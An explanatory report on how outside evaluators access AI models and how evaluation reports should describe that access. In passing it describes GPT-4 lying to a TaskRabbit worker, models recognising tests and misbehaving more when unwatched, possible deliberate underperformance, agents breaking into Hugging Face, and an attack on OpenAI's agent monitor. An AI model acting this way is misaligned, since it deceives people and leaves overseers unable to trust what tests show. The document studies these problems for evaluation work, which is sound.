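# What external evaluators of AI models are given access to, and how their reports should say so

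## Why external evaluation depends on what the developer shows

External evaluation of an AI model means that people outside the developer, the company that trained the model, test it or check the company's claims about its safety. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers run many tests of their own, but outsiders bring specialist knowledge (of pathogens or computer intrusion, for example) and ideas for tests that the developer hadn't thought of. They also usually have less to gain or lose from the results.

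External evaluators work with whatever the developer gives them. Suppose a team reports that it saw no sign that a model could help someone make a weapon. That finding is fairly strong if the team spent a month with an unfiltered model and the developer's own test records, but weak if it had three days with the public chatbot. Readers need to know what access the team had to judge how strong the finding is.

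### Who the evaluators are and what they produce

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Nonprofits do much of the work that reaches the news. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own, SecureBio tests what they can do in biology, and Transluce studies their behaviour more broadly. Commercial evaluators include Scale AI, whose main business is supplying training data, and the consultancy Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to business customers. Among governments, Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States set up an AI Safety Institute inside its Department of Commerce.

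The most familiar product of external evaluation is a report on a particular model. METR lists fifteen of these between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. Evaluators also review developers' arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey on the model's use was poor evidence about risk because of its sample size and question framing.

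Other work looks further inside the company and could not be done through a public chat window. An October 2026 entry in *Updates*, METR's list of publications, describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

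### The technical terms

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on guarded servers.

When someone types a question, the computer runs it through the weights in many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called *activations*, change with every input. The final layer produces the *output probabilities*, one for each word (or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might put 97% on "Paris" and a small share on "Lyon". An ordinary user sees only the resulting word. Developers have a reason to hide the probabilities, because an outsider can use them to work out details such as the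 model's size, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. A developer might fine-tune a model on polite refusals so that it declines to explain how to build a bomb. An evaluator might fine-tune the same model on worked biology problems to find out how good at biology someone could make it. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. If a tester receives a model in March and the developer keeps training it until April, the public gets a different checkpoint from the one tested.

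*Safeguards* are measures the developer adds to prevent misuse. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and built classifiers, which are separate programs that help the company spot forbidden uses. A test with the safeguards on measures the product, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do for someone who gets past them.

OpenAI described those measures in a *system card*, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model with test results and known dangers. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* also includes an example of a *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In one test, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to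 reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A tester who saw only the reply could not have told whether the false statement was a mistake or deliberate.

A *non-disclosure agreement* is a contract in which the evaluator promises to keep certain things secret. A biologist who spends a week testing an unreleased model may have to sign one, and may then need the developer's permission to tell colleagues what the model could do, or that it exists.

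### Why the developer decides

External evaluators depend on the developer mostly because the developer has the model. Before release, nobody else has a copy, so evaluators test the model through access that the company grants and can withdraw. The exception is a model whose weights are published. METR evaluated models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. But those models were already out, so a warning could no longer affect the decision to release them. Published weights also do not come with the training data, the developer's internal test results or its record of things that went wrong.

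According to NPR, no law requires developers to bring in outside evaluators or sets how thorough the evaluations should be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, and then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British institute also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

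Developers have decent reasons to hold things back. Charnock and colleagues note that someone could steal the weights or misuse a model that has no refusals, and that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. They think developers can probably manage these problems with ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. That seems right for most of them, but a leak of weights would be hard to undo, so a company could reasonably be more cautious there than an outsider would like. However, the developer weighing these reasons also has a commercial interest in how the evaluation turns out.

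Evaluators are also under a subtler pressure to stay on good terms with developers, since one that makes itself unwelcome may not get access to the next model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access to models and free use of them. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to remain cordial with the companies. This pressure shouldn't be overstated, since METR's verdict on the Anthropic risk report was critical. Developers have more direct control over the evidence, so even an entirely honest evaluator may be reporting on evidence that the developer selected.

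### Reaching a system and seeing into it

How an evaluator reaches a system is a separate question from what the evaluator sees there. Working inside the company may not be the most privileged position, but it sounds like it, so people often confuse the two questions.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessment teams but excludes the model architecture (the design of the network), customer data and legally privileged information. An evaluator working on site may also never see the weights, while a remote tester who can only send questions to the model can sometimes read its raw chain of thought.

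An evaluator can also learn a great deal from the developer's documents and staff. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. To review it, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review of it. Anthropic also answered questions in writing, and METR interviewed key employees. METR could not have obtained this confidential material by querying the model. Readers therefore learn little about what an evaluator saw from the terms "on-site", "remote" and "employee-level" alone, and researchers have published classifications that separate the different kinds of access.

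### History, 2023 to autumn 2026

The first widely known outside tests of this kind were on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR, then a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), dates its report on them to March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 so that it could test whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and gave it tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person.

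The versions that ARC tested were ineffective at this. But ARC could not fine-tune them, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Weakness in both respects had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the body of the system card that ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote only that "the current model" probably could not yet do such things. Someone who read only the introduction could easily have mistaken a preliminary result about early versions for a conclusion about the released model.

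Little happened for a while after that. In 2024 critics complained that the companies hardly used external evaluators before release, and METR's own list has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, when it reported on GPT-4o. The list covers only one organisation, so it isn't conclusive, but METR was the obvious organisation for the companies to ask.

Governments then became involved, on a voluntary basis. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 letting the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, and that the US and UK institutes published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers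 could decide whether to be tested under this arrangement and whether the institute would get the results.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies became a public issue only in the autumn of 2026. That July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and in September a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and the right to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged "independent evaluators with employee-like access" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

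OpenAI pledged to give external assessors "employee-like" access. It named the first four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and people immediately began arguing over whether it had kept its word. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI stressed that assessors would get model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needed them. Both can be true, because employees have many kinds of access and the pledge did not specify which ones it covered.

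### The order of the work

Someone who has to arrange an evaluation, or decide how far to believe one, can avoid that sort of muddle by taking the questions in order:

1. Classify the access: the route to the system, the material on view there, and the time allowed.
2. Match it to the claim, and ask whether that access could support what the evaluator wants to conclude.
3. Arrange it, down to who opens the accounts, finds the records and frees staff for interviews.
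4. Protect the weights, trade secrets and hazardous details that the evaluator will come near.
5. Agree before the work starts what the evaluator may publish, and who can strike passages out.
6. Check what laws and codes require of either side.
7. Write down what the evaluators received, saw, heard from staff and did not see.
8. Judge the findings against that record.

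## Classifying access by route, material and time

The route to a system and the material on view there fit naturally into a grid. Time and computing power need a separate note.

### A grid of routes and material

The rows of the grid are the routes. Physical access means being on the developer's premises or using its machines. Procedural access is the right to read documents and records, question staff and follow internal processes. Interactive access is the ability to send inputs to the model and observe what it does.

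The columns list the material the evaluator can see. Outputs are the model's ordinary replies. Model internals are the weights, activations, output probabilities and *gradients*, which show how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Sensitive content is other material that a developer guards, such as training data, source code or the *raw chain of thought*, which users usually see only in summary.

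| Route | Outputs | Model internals | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Watching an unreleased model answer questions on a company workstation | Examining activations in a locked room at the developer's office | Reading samples of training data on a laptop that stays in the building |
| Procedural | Reading saved transcripts of the developer's own tests | Interviewing the engineers who study the model's activations | Reading an unredacted risk report or the record of past incidents |
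| Interactive | Sending questions over the internet and reading the replies | Requesting the output probabilities with each reply | Reading the raw chain of thought behind each reply |

This grid organizes the material and isn't an established standard. Published classifications don't seem to use these three routes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) has three similar-sounding categories (technical, physical and legal), but uses them to sort ways of preventing leaks. The closest precedent in structure is *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024). It distinguishes which part of a model someone can reach, what they may do with it (query, inspect, fine-tune or modify it), and which group they belong to, such as government institutes, trusted auditors or the general public.

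One evaluator can have several kinds of access. For example, someone who reads files at the developer's office has both physical and procedural access, and a report should mention both.

The procedural row covers a wide range of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 kinds of access that an auditor might have, and only seven involve using the model or looking inside it. Many of the others are records and conversations, such as board minutes, approval emails, organisation charts, a seat in meetings and casual chats with employees. A reader told that an evaluator had "procedural access" therefore still needs to know which documents and which people that included.

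### Time, query volume and compute

Two evaluators in the same cell of the grid can do very different amounts of work, most obviously because one may have more time. Charnock and colleagues point out that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so they rely on the tools they already have. But a longer window makes it more likely that the public gets a different checkpoint from the one tested.

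The start and end dates of an evaluation can also overstate how much access the evaluators had. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results, and overloaded providers that swap in a weaker version of the model without telling anyone. A team with fifteen days of access may have had the right model working on only nine of them. A report should give the number of usable days as well as the start and end dates.

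Query volume matters because some failures are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 3,000. If the developer allows the evaluator 100 queries a day, a week of access gives 700 queries and about a 50% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, while the 3,000-query test takes a month. Readers therefore learn little from "one week of access" unless the report also gives the *rate limit*, the cap on how many queries an evaluator can send in a given period.

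Better material can partly make up for fewer queries. If the dangerous behaviour depends on a single word, such as whether the model answers "yes" to a request, an evaluator who can see the output probabilities can read a 0.1% chance of "yes" from a single query. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that probabilities reduce the random variation in results, so an evaluator who is short of time can reach a statistically sound answer from fewer samples. Extra documents help less when evaluators have little time to read them.

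Compute, the processing power that the evaluator can use, is another limit. If a test has an AI agent work on a task for eight hours and the evaluator wants 50 repeats, the runs add up to 400 hours. Running one agent at a time would take almost 17 days, while running all 50 at once would take eight hours. Fine-tuning needs compute too, so permission to fine-tune a large model is of little use to a nonprofit that can't get the machines to do it.

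### The published classifications

The most widely used terms, *black-box*, *grey-box* and *white-box*, come from security and software testing. Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits to argue that auditors need to do more than query a system. In their definitions, an auditor with black-box access can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it.

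They also introduced *outside-the-box access*, or access to information about how the developer built and uses the system: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. This is separate from white-box access, though people sometimes treat it as a step beyond it. A developer could let an auditor copy every weight without disclosing anything about the training data, or share all of this information without letting the auditor query the model.

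An earlier classification had a more practical purpose. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, wanted to work out what a developer should offer outside researchers through an *API* (application programming interface), a channel through which one program can send requests to another automatically. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed, and sorted that access into five categories:

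- *Sampling*: sending prompts and reading the output, possibly with the output probabilities and control over how the model picks each word.
- *Fine-tuning*: with a choice of several training methods.
- *Inspecting*: reading the weights, activations or gradients.
- *Modifying*: changing the weights or activations directly.
- *Meta*: training data, checkpoints, related models of different sizes, and information about the design.

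The colour terms omit the useful distinction between inspecting a model and modifying it. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a model gives a false answer. With inspection alone she has only a correlation, but if she can also modify the activations, she can suppress the pattern and see whether the false answers stop. The phrase "grey-box access to activations" doesn't specify whether she could modify them or only inspect them.

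These categories weren't designed for grading evaluations, though, and they don't include time. Charnock and colleagues wanted to give developers, evaluators and policymakers a common vocabulary for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they separately describe access to the model, information about the model, and the length of the evaluation. For access to the model, they keep the black, grey and white labels.

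They divide information into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. A developer can disclose each kind at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For training data, for example, a minimal disclosure includes the topics that the developer excluded. A substantial one adds an estimate of how much potentially dangerous material got past the filters. At the comprehensive level, evaluators can query the datasets under controls.

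Charnock and colleagues then bundle the three aspects into Access Levels, partly to make the word "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice more specific. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The bundles don't quite match these labels. At both AL1 and AL2, evaluators get at least 20 business days and only minimal information about the training data. AL1 also includes details of the safety filters that the paper elsewhere classes as substantial information. A reader who knows only that an evaluation was "at AL2" could easily assume that the evaluators were told more about the training data than they were.

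The separate descriptions seem more useful than the bundles because, as Charnock and colleagues themselves say, a developer doesn't have to offer the same level of access on every dimension.

Brundage and colleagues were interested in auditing whole companies, including their security and internal decision-making. They also propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit as a whole deserves. Their table of access has black-, grey- and white-box levels, each including the one before, and lists outside-the-box access separately. They include different things under outside-the-box access than Casper and colleagues do, which causes some of the confusion described below.

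None of these schemes has become standard. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no common framework existed. That April, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommended that the field adopt a shared set of access levels.

### De facto white-box access

Casper and colleagues coined another term, *de facto white-box access*, for an arrangement in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights. The evaluator sends code to the developer's servers, where the weights stay, and gets the results back.

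In one version they describe, the developer gives the evaluator a mock model and mock data, which the evaluator can inspect in full. The evaluator writes an analysis, debugs it on the mock, and submits the finished code to be run on the real model. This is slower than working on the real weights, but the evaluator can find out in advance whether the code works.

In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, de facto white-box access permits everything that white-box access does except copying the weights. To meet the definition, the evaluator must be able to run any analysis that uses the weights. If a developer offers only three approved analyses, the evaluator can't follow up a surprising result with a fourth, so "grey-box" would be a more accurate label even though all three may use the weights. OpenAI's interface for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 is an example of this restricted access. Customers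 could run one algorithm that changed the weights, and Casper and colleagues say that auditors would need something much more flexible.

It is also hard to let evaluators run any analysis while keeping the weights secret. If an evaluator learns that an activation was 2, and that the activation multiplied by a certain weight was 6, they can work out that the weight is 3. With enough results like this, someone could rebuild parts of the model without downloading it. But Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. A simple ban on releasing weights would therefore block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection.

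Whether to call this arrangement grey or white is partly a matter of taste. Casper and colleagues call it a very light shade of grey, while *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) places it on a separate level between grey and white. Auditors who examine a model in a secure room at the developer's offices are also a borderline case. Casper and colleagues describe them as having unrestricted white-box access, but the room is meant to stop the model leaking, so these auditors presumably can't take a copy away either. Their access looks a lot like the de facto kind with a shorter wait for results.

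As of January 2026, there was little experience with any of this on leading commercial models. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Brundage and colleagues reported that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried PySyft, software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

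### Where the classifications disagree

The table compares how three of the classifications place the same five items.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | Not classified | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the method | Outside-the-box |
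| Safeguards-off model | Not classified | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Model information | Outside-the-box |

The raw chain of thought is hard to classify because it is an output that developers treat as secret. Charnock and colleagues call it black-box, which is reasonable because it is text the model produces in response to a prompt. Brundage and colleagues classify it inconsistently. Their table of access levels lists it as grey-box, a longer list in the same paper groups it with activations and gradients as "model internals", and their description of the lowest assurance level mentions it alongside black-box API access.

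Access to a model's chain of thought belongs on the grid under interactive access to sensitive content. Classing it with the model's internals seems like a mistake, because an evaluator who reads every word of a chain of thought still hasn't seen the activations that produced it. Brundage and colleagues note that in some pilots the developer shared a fixed set of examples instead of the chain of thought for each query. The evaluator then has procedural rather than interactive access, and only to some documents, which the developer may have picked.

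Fine-tuning through an interface is also awkward to classify, because the evaluator changes the weights without seeing them. A biologist might upload 5,000 worked problems and, a day later, receive the address of a modified model that she can question like any other. Bucknall and Trager avoid the difficulty by giving fine-tuning its own category. Charnock and colleagues divide it by how much the evaluator controls. Training on the evaluator's own data counts as grey-box, while training with the evaluator's own *loss function* (the formula that scores the model's errors and so determines how the weights change) counts as white-box.

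That division makes sense, but "we fine-tuned the model" leaves it out, along with whether the developer screened the training examples. If the developer's filter removed the 800 problems about pathogens, the biologist tested something much milder than she intended. On the grid, she has interactive access to internals, with a note that she could change them but not read them.

A *safeguards-off model*, which developers often call "helpful-only", is a version without the refusals or filters of the public product. Evaluators question it in exactly the way they would question the public version, which explains why Charnock and colleagues call it black-box. Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box, perhaps because the developer has to supply something extra. Neither label is very informative here, since the evaluator is looking at a different model rather than looking deeper into the same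 one. (On the grid, its replies may also count as sensitive content if they contain hazardous detail.)

So the grid needs a line underneath that names the version. "Safeguards off" is too vague, because a developer can switch off the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs but leave in place the training that makes the model refuse. Charnock and colleagues list the two as separate kinds of access for this reason.

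Other papers use the same colour terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses what auditors should be able to demand, defines white-box access as covering the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. Brundage and colleagues are inconsistent, as their glossary counts training data as part of white-box access but their table excludes it.

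Definitions of "grey-box" conflict even more. *AI Forensics* is about investigating an AI system after something has gone wrong, and its typical grey-box investigator is a business that uses another company's model. That business has the logs, the instructions it gave the model and a record of the model's actions, but no access to the model's internals. This definition suits the paper's purpose, because an investigator reconstructing an incident needs the logs first. But a grey-box evaluator in Casper and colleagues' sense might have thousands of output probabilities and no logs, so the two have almost no access in common.

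Even with agreed definitions, a single scale from black-box to white-box access would be somewhat misleading. Kembery and colleagues warn that calling access a "spectrum" suggests that each step brings a proportional gain in what people can do, and that the gain is the same in every field. They also point out that the steps overlap, since someone with access to one part of a model can sometimes extract information about another. For example, output probabilities can reveal a model's size.

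### Three invented evaluators

The grid is easiest to judge on particular cases, so here are three invented ones.

A biologist spends three weeks testing an unreleased model from her office. She sends 6,000 questions through an API, and every reply includes the raw chain of thought. She has interactive access to outputs and sensitive content, but no access to anything in the table's other rows.

If her report calls this "deep" access, readers may assume that she looked inside the model or read the company's files. She did neither, and she doesn't know whether the developer's own biology tests gave a different answer or whether her questions were in the training data. "White-box" would be false under any of the definitions above. Charnock and colleagues would classify her access as "black-box", but that term omits the 6,000 chains of thought she received. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January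 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received chains of thought, so a reader comparing her work with an ordinary black-box test would want to know that she had them.

The second evaluator, a safety engineer, spends two months at the developer's headquarters. He reads the source code, the incident records and the unredacted reports of internal tests, and he interviews twelve staff members. He never runs the model. His access is physical and procedural, and it covers sensitive content and any model outputs included in the test reports.

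"Deep" is arguably a fair label for this evaluator's access, since Brundage and colleagues use the word for organisational records as well as model internals. But it leaves out the fact that everything he knows about the model's behaviour came from the developer. If the internal testers asked bad questions, he might notice from the paperwork, but he couldn't ask better ones and see how the model responded. "White-box" would be worse. It is partly defensible, because he saw the source code and some definitions of white-box access include that, but most readers would assume he had also examined weights and activations, which he never saw.

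The third is a researcher who wants to know whether the model can internally tell a test from ordinary use. She writes her analysis on a mock model, and over ten days the developer runs it 25 times on the real weights. Company staff check each set of results before releasing it to her. They release 20 sets and withhold five, saying these could reveal the model's design. On the grid, she has interactive access to internals. This is also de facto white-box access, since she could choose her own analyses.

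Shortening that to "white-box" would leave out the staff who stood between her and the results. She can't tell whether the five missing sets are harmless or are the ones in which the pattern she was looking for was strongest. She also has to take the developer's word that the code ran on the model the public will use. Despite her access to the weights, she may never have read a reply from the model, so the biologist in Toronto knows far more than she does about what it would say to someone who asked for help with a weapon.

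## Choosing the model access that a claim requires

An evaluator should decide what she wants to claim before she asks for access, because some claims need much more access than others. She can show that a model can do something dangerous with one recorded success, which she may get through an ordinary chat window. To show that it can't, she has to rule out other reasons why it might have failed, such as a refusal, poor prompts, or the model recognising the test and holding back. Deeper access is useful mostly because it helps her rule these out.

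### What each kind of access can support

An evaluator with access only to the public product can support claims about what customers will encounter, for example that a chatbot wrote 12 of the 400 phishing emails she requested. She can't say much about what the model could do without its safeguards. Rate limits may also prevent her from collecting enough responses, and any bad result comes too late to affect the release because the product is already public.

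Testing a pre-release model with its safeguards on lets evaluators answer the same questions early enough for the developer to act on the results. This is a good way to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. An evaluator who finds six can report them, but she can't report that there are only six, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and her total depends on which tricks she thought of.

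A model with its safeguards turned off will try to answer dangerous questions, so its scores can support claims about what the model is able to do. Evaluators who also ask the safeguarded version the same questions can estimate how much protection the safeguards add. Results from the safeguards-off model alone can't support claims about how the product responds to customers.

The raw chain of thought can show that a false statement was deliberate, as it did with GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker. A chain with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the model wasn't being deceptive, because the model may leave out things that affected its answer.

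Output probabilities mostly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs, as in the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of "yes". They support claims about how often a model does something that can be recognized from a word or two of its output. They help much less with a two-page laboratory protocol, because its danger doesn't depend on any single word.

Fine-tuning supports claims about what someone else could turn the model into. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify, because the developer either publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. But misbehaviour in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the original would misbehave.

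An evaluator who can read activations can train a *probe*, a small program that estimates from the activations whether a concept such as deception is present. If she can also change the activations, she can *steer* the model by adding or subtracting the pattern for that concept, then observe how its behaviour changes. With gradients, she can calculate which small changes to the input or activations would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of trying thousands of prompts. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks on a model's internals can uncover capabilities and misbehaviour that questioning does not. Steering can support a claim about causes, such as that a model behaves well partly because it represents the situation as a test. A probe's failure to detect deception is weak evidence that there is none, since the probe may not work.

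Earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the final model answers 30% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, while a checkpoint from before its safety training answers 60%. Either the safety training reduced the model's ability in chemistry or the final model is underperforming on purpose, and the evaluator can investigate which. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) makes similar comparisons on the Olmo 3 models, measuring how strongly checkpoints from each stage of training respond to steering. But testing an earlier checkpoint can't replace testing the released model, which may have learned a good deal since that checkpoint.

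### A worked case: "this model cannot give serious help"

Suppose a biologist wants to conclude that a model cannot give serious help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. She has 200 questions about the laboratory work involved, and specialists in the field get 60% of them right. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

She starts with the safeguarded version, which refuses 188 of the 200 questions and gives vague answers to the other 12. She can report that the safeguarded model refused 94% of these questions when she asked them in this way. If the developer claims only that its product refuses such requests, that may be all she needs. But the refusals don't show whether the model could answer without its safeguards, so she can't conclude that it is unable to help. That conclusion could prove false if someone found a jailbreak or stole the weights, or if the developer loosened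 the filters because customers complained.

She then gets a version without safeguards, which attempts every question and answers 70 correctly, or 35%. This score measures ability. A score of 65% would have cast serious doubt on her claim, and she would hardly have needed more access. The 35% score is consistent with her claim, but it could still have other causes. Her prompts may have been clumsy, or the model may have needed a search tool that a real user would have. The developer may also have removed the refusals without removing a trained habit of being vague about pathogens. The raw chain of thought would let her check whether the model worked out better answers than it gave.

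Next she fine-tunes the model on 2,000 worked problems from ordinary biology. The score rises to 110 correct answers, or 55%. None of the problems contained the answers to her test, so much of the knowledge was probably in the model already, and the training made it more willing or better able to use it. The earlier score of 35% looked reassuring, but 55% is close to the specialists' score. ARC had to run its early tests of GPT-4 without fine-tuning, so they could have missed a gap like this.

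The content of the training set matters because, if she had trained the model on the answers themselves, the higher score would show only that it could memorise them. Charnock and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to get a more reliable upper bound on capability. That is right if "upper bound" is read loosely, since someone with more money or better data might push the score higher.

No amount of access to the model would fully settle her original claim, because "serious help" is about what a person can achieve with the model. Someone might get 110 good answers and still fail in the lab. To test the claim, she would need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. If the fine-tuned score had stayed at 35%, she could have reported that the model did much worse than specialists on her questions, with safeguards off and after fine-tuning on a stated set of examples. Her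 evidence would support that claim, which is narrower than "cannot".

### Evaluation awareness

All of this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it becomes a problem when recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Tests often contain many clues that they are tests. For example, a test might place an AI agent in a made-up company with six tidy emails, one of which contains the password it isn't supposed to use.

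Sometimes the model writes in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test. Researchers call this *verbalized* evaluation awareness, and several developers now report how often it happens, but the rate is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the British institute's figures for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who read only the chains of thought might have concluded that the newer model was worse at spotting tests. Asking afterwards isn't conclusive either, since the question itself may prompt a model to notice.

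Recognising a test matters much more if it changes how the model behaves. The clearest evidence that it does comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3, described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Working with OpenAI, the researchers edited the model's reasoning. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have found the problem but understated it by almost half.

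Results on other models are more mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks of this kind had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In another, the size and direction of steering's effect on behaviour varied by model. Many models also seldom mention tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, though the prompts concerned users' preferences and weren't safety tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested wasn't distorting the results much, but adds "Yet", implying that this could change.

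### Apollo Research's argument for deeper access

In the same May 2026 article, Apollo Research argues that tests for *loss of control*, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, need deeper access because of evaluation awareness. A deceptive model that recognises tests could behave harmlessly in all of them and differently after release. Reading the chain of thought reveals this recognition only when the model writes it down. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. A newer Anthropic tool, the *natural-language autoencoder*, turns activations into written descriptions, which showed signs of awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model had never mentioned it.

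From this, Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. As a minimum, it asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. Anthropic has suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo also asks for *steerable endpoints*, which would let an outside evaluator run the same test without necessarily seeing the weights. Finally, it asks that outsiders get access equivalent to any that a developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

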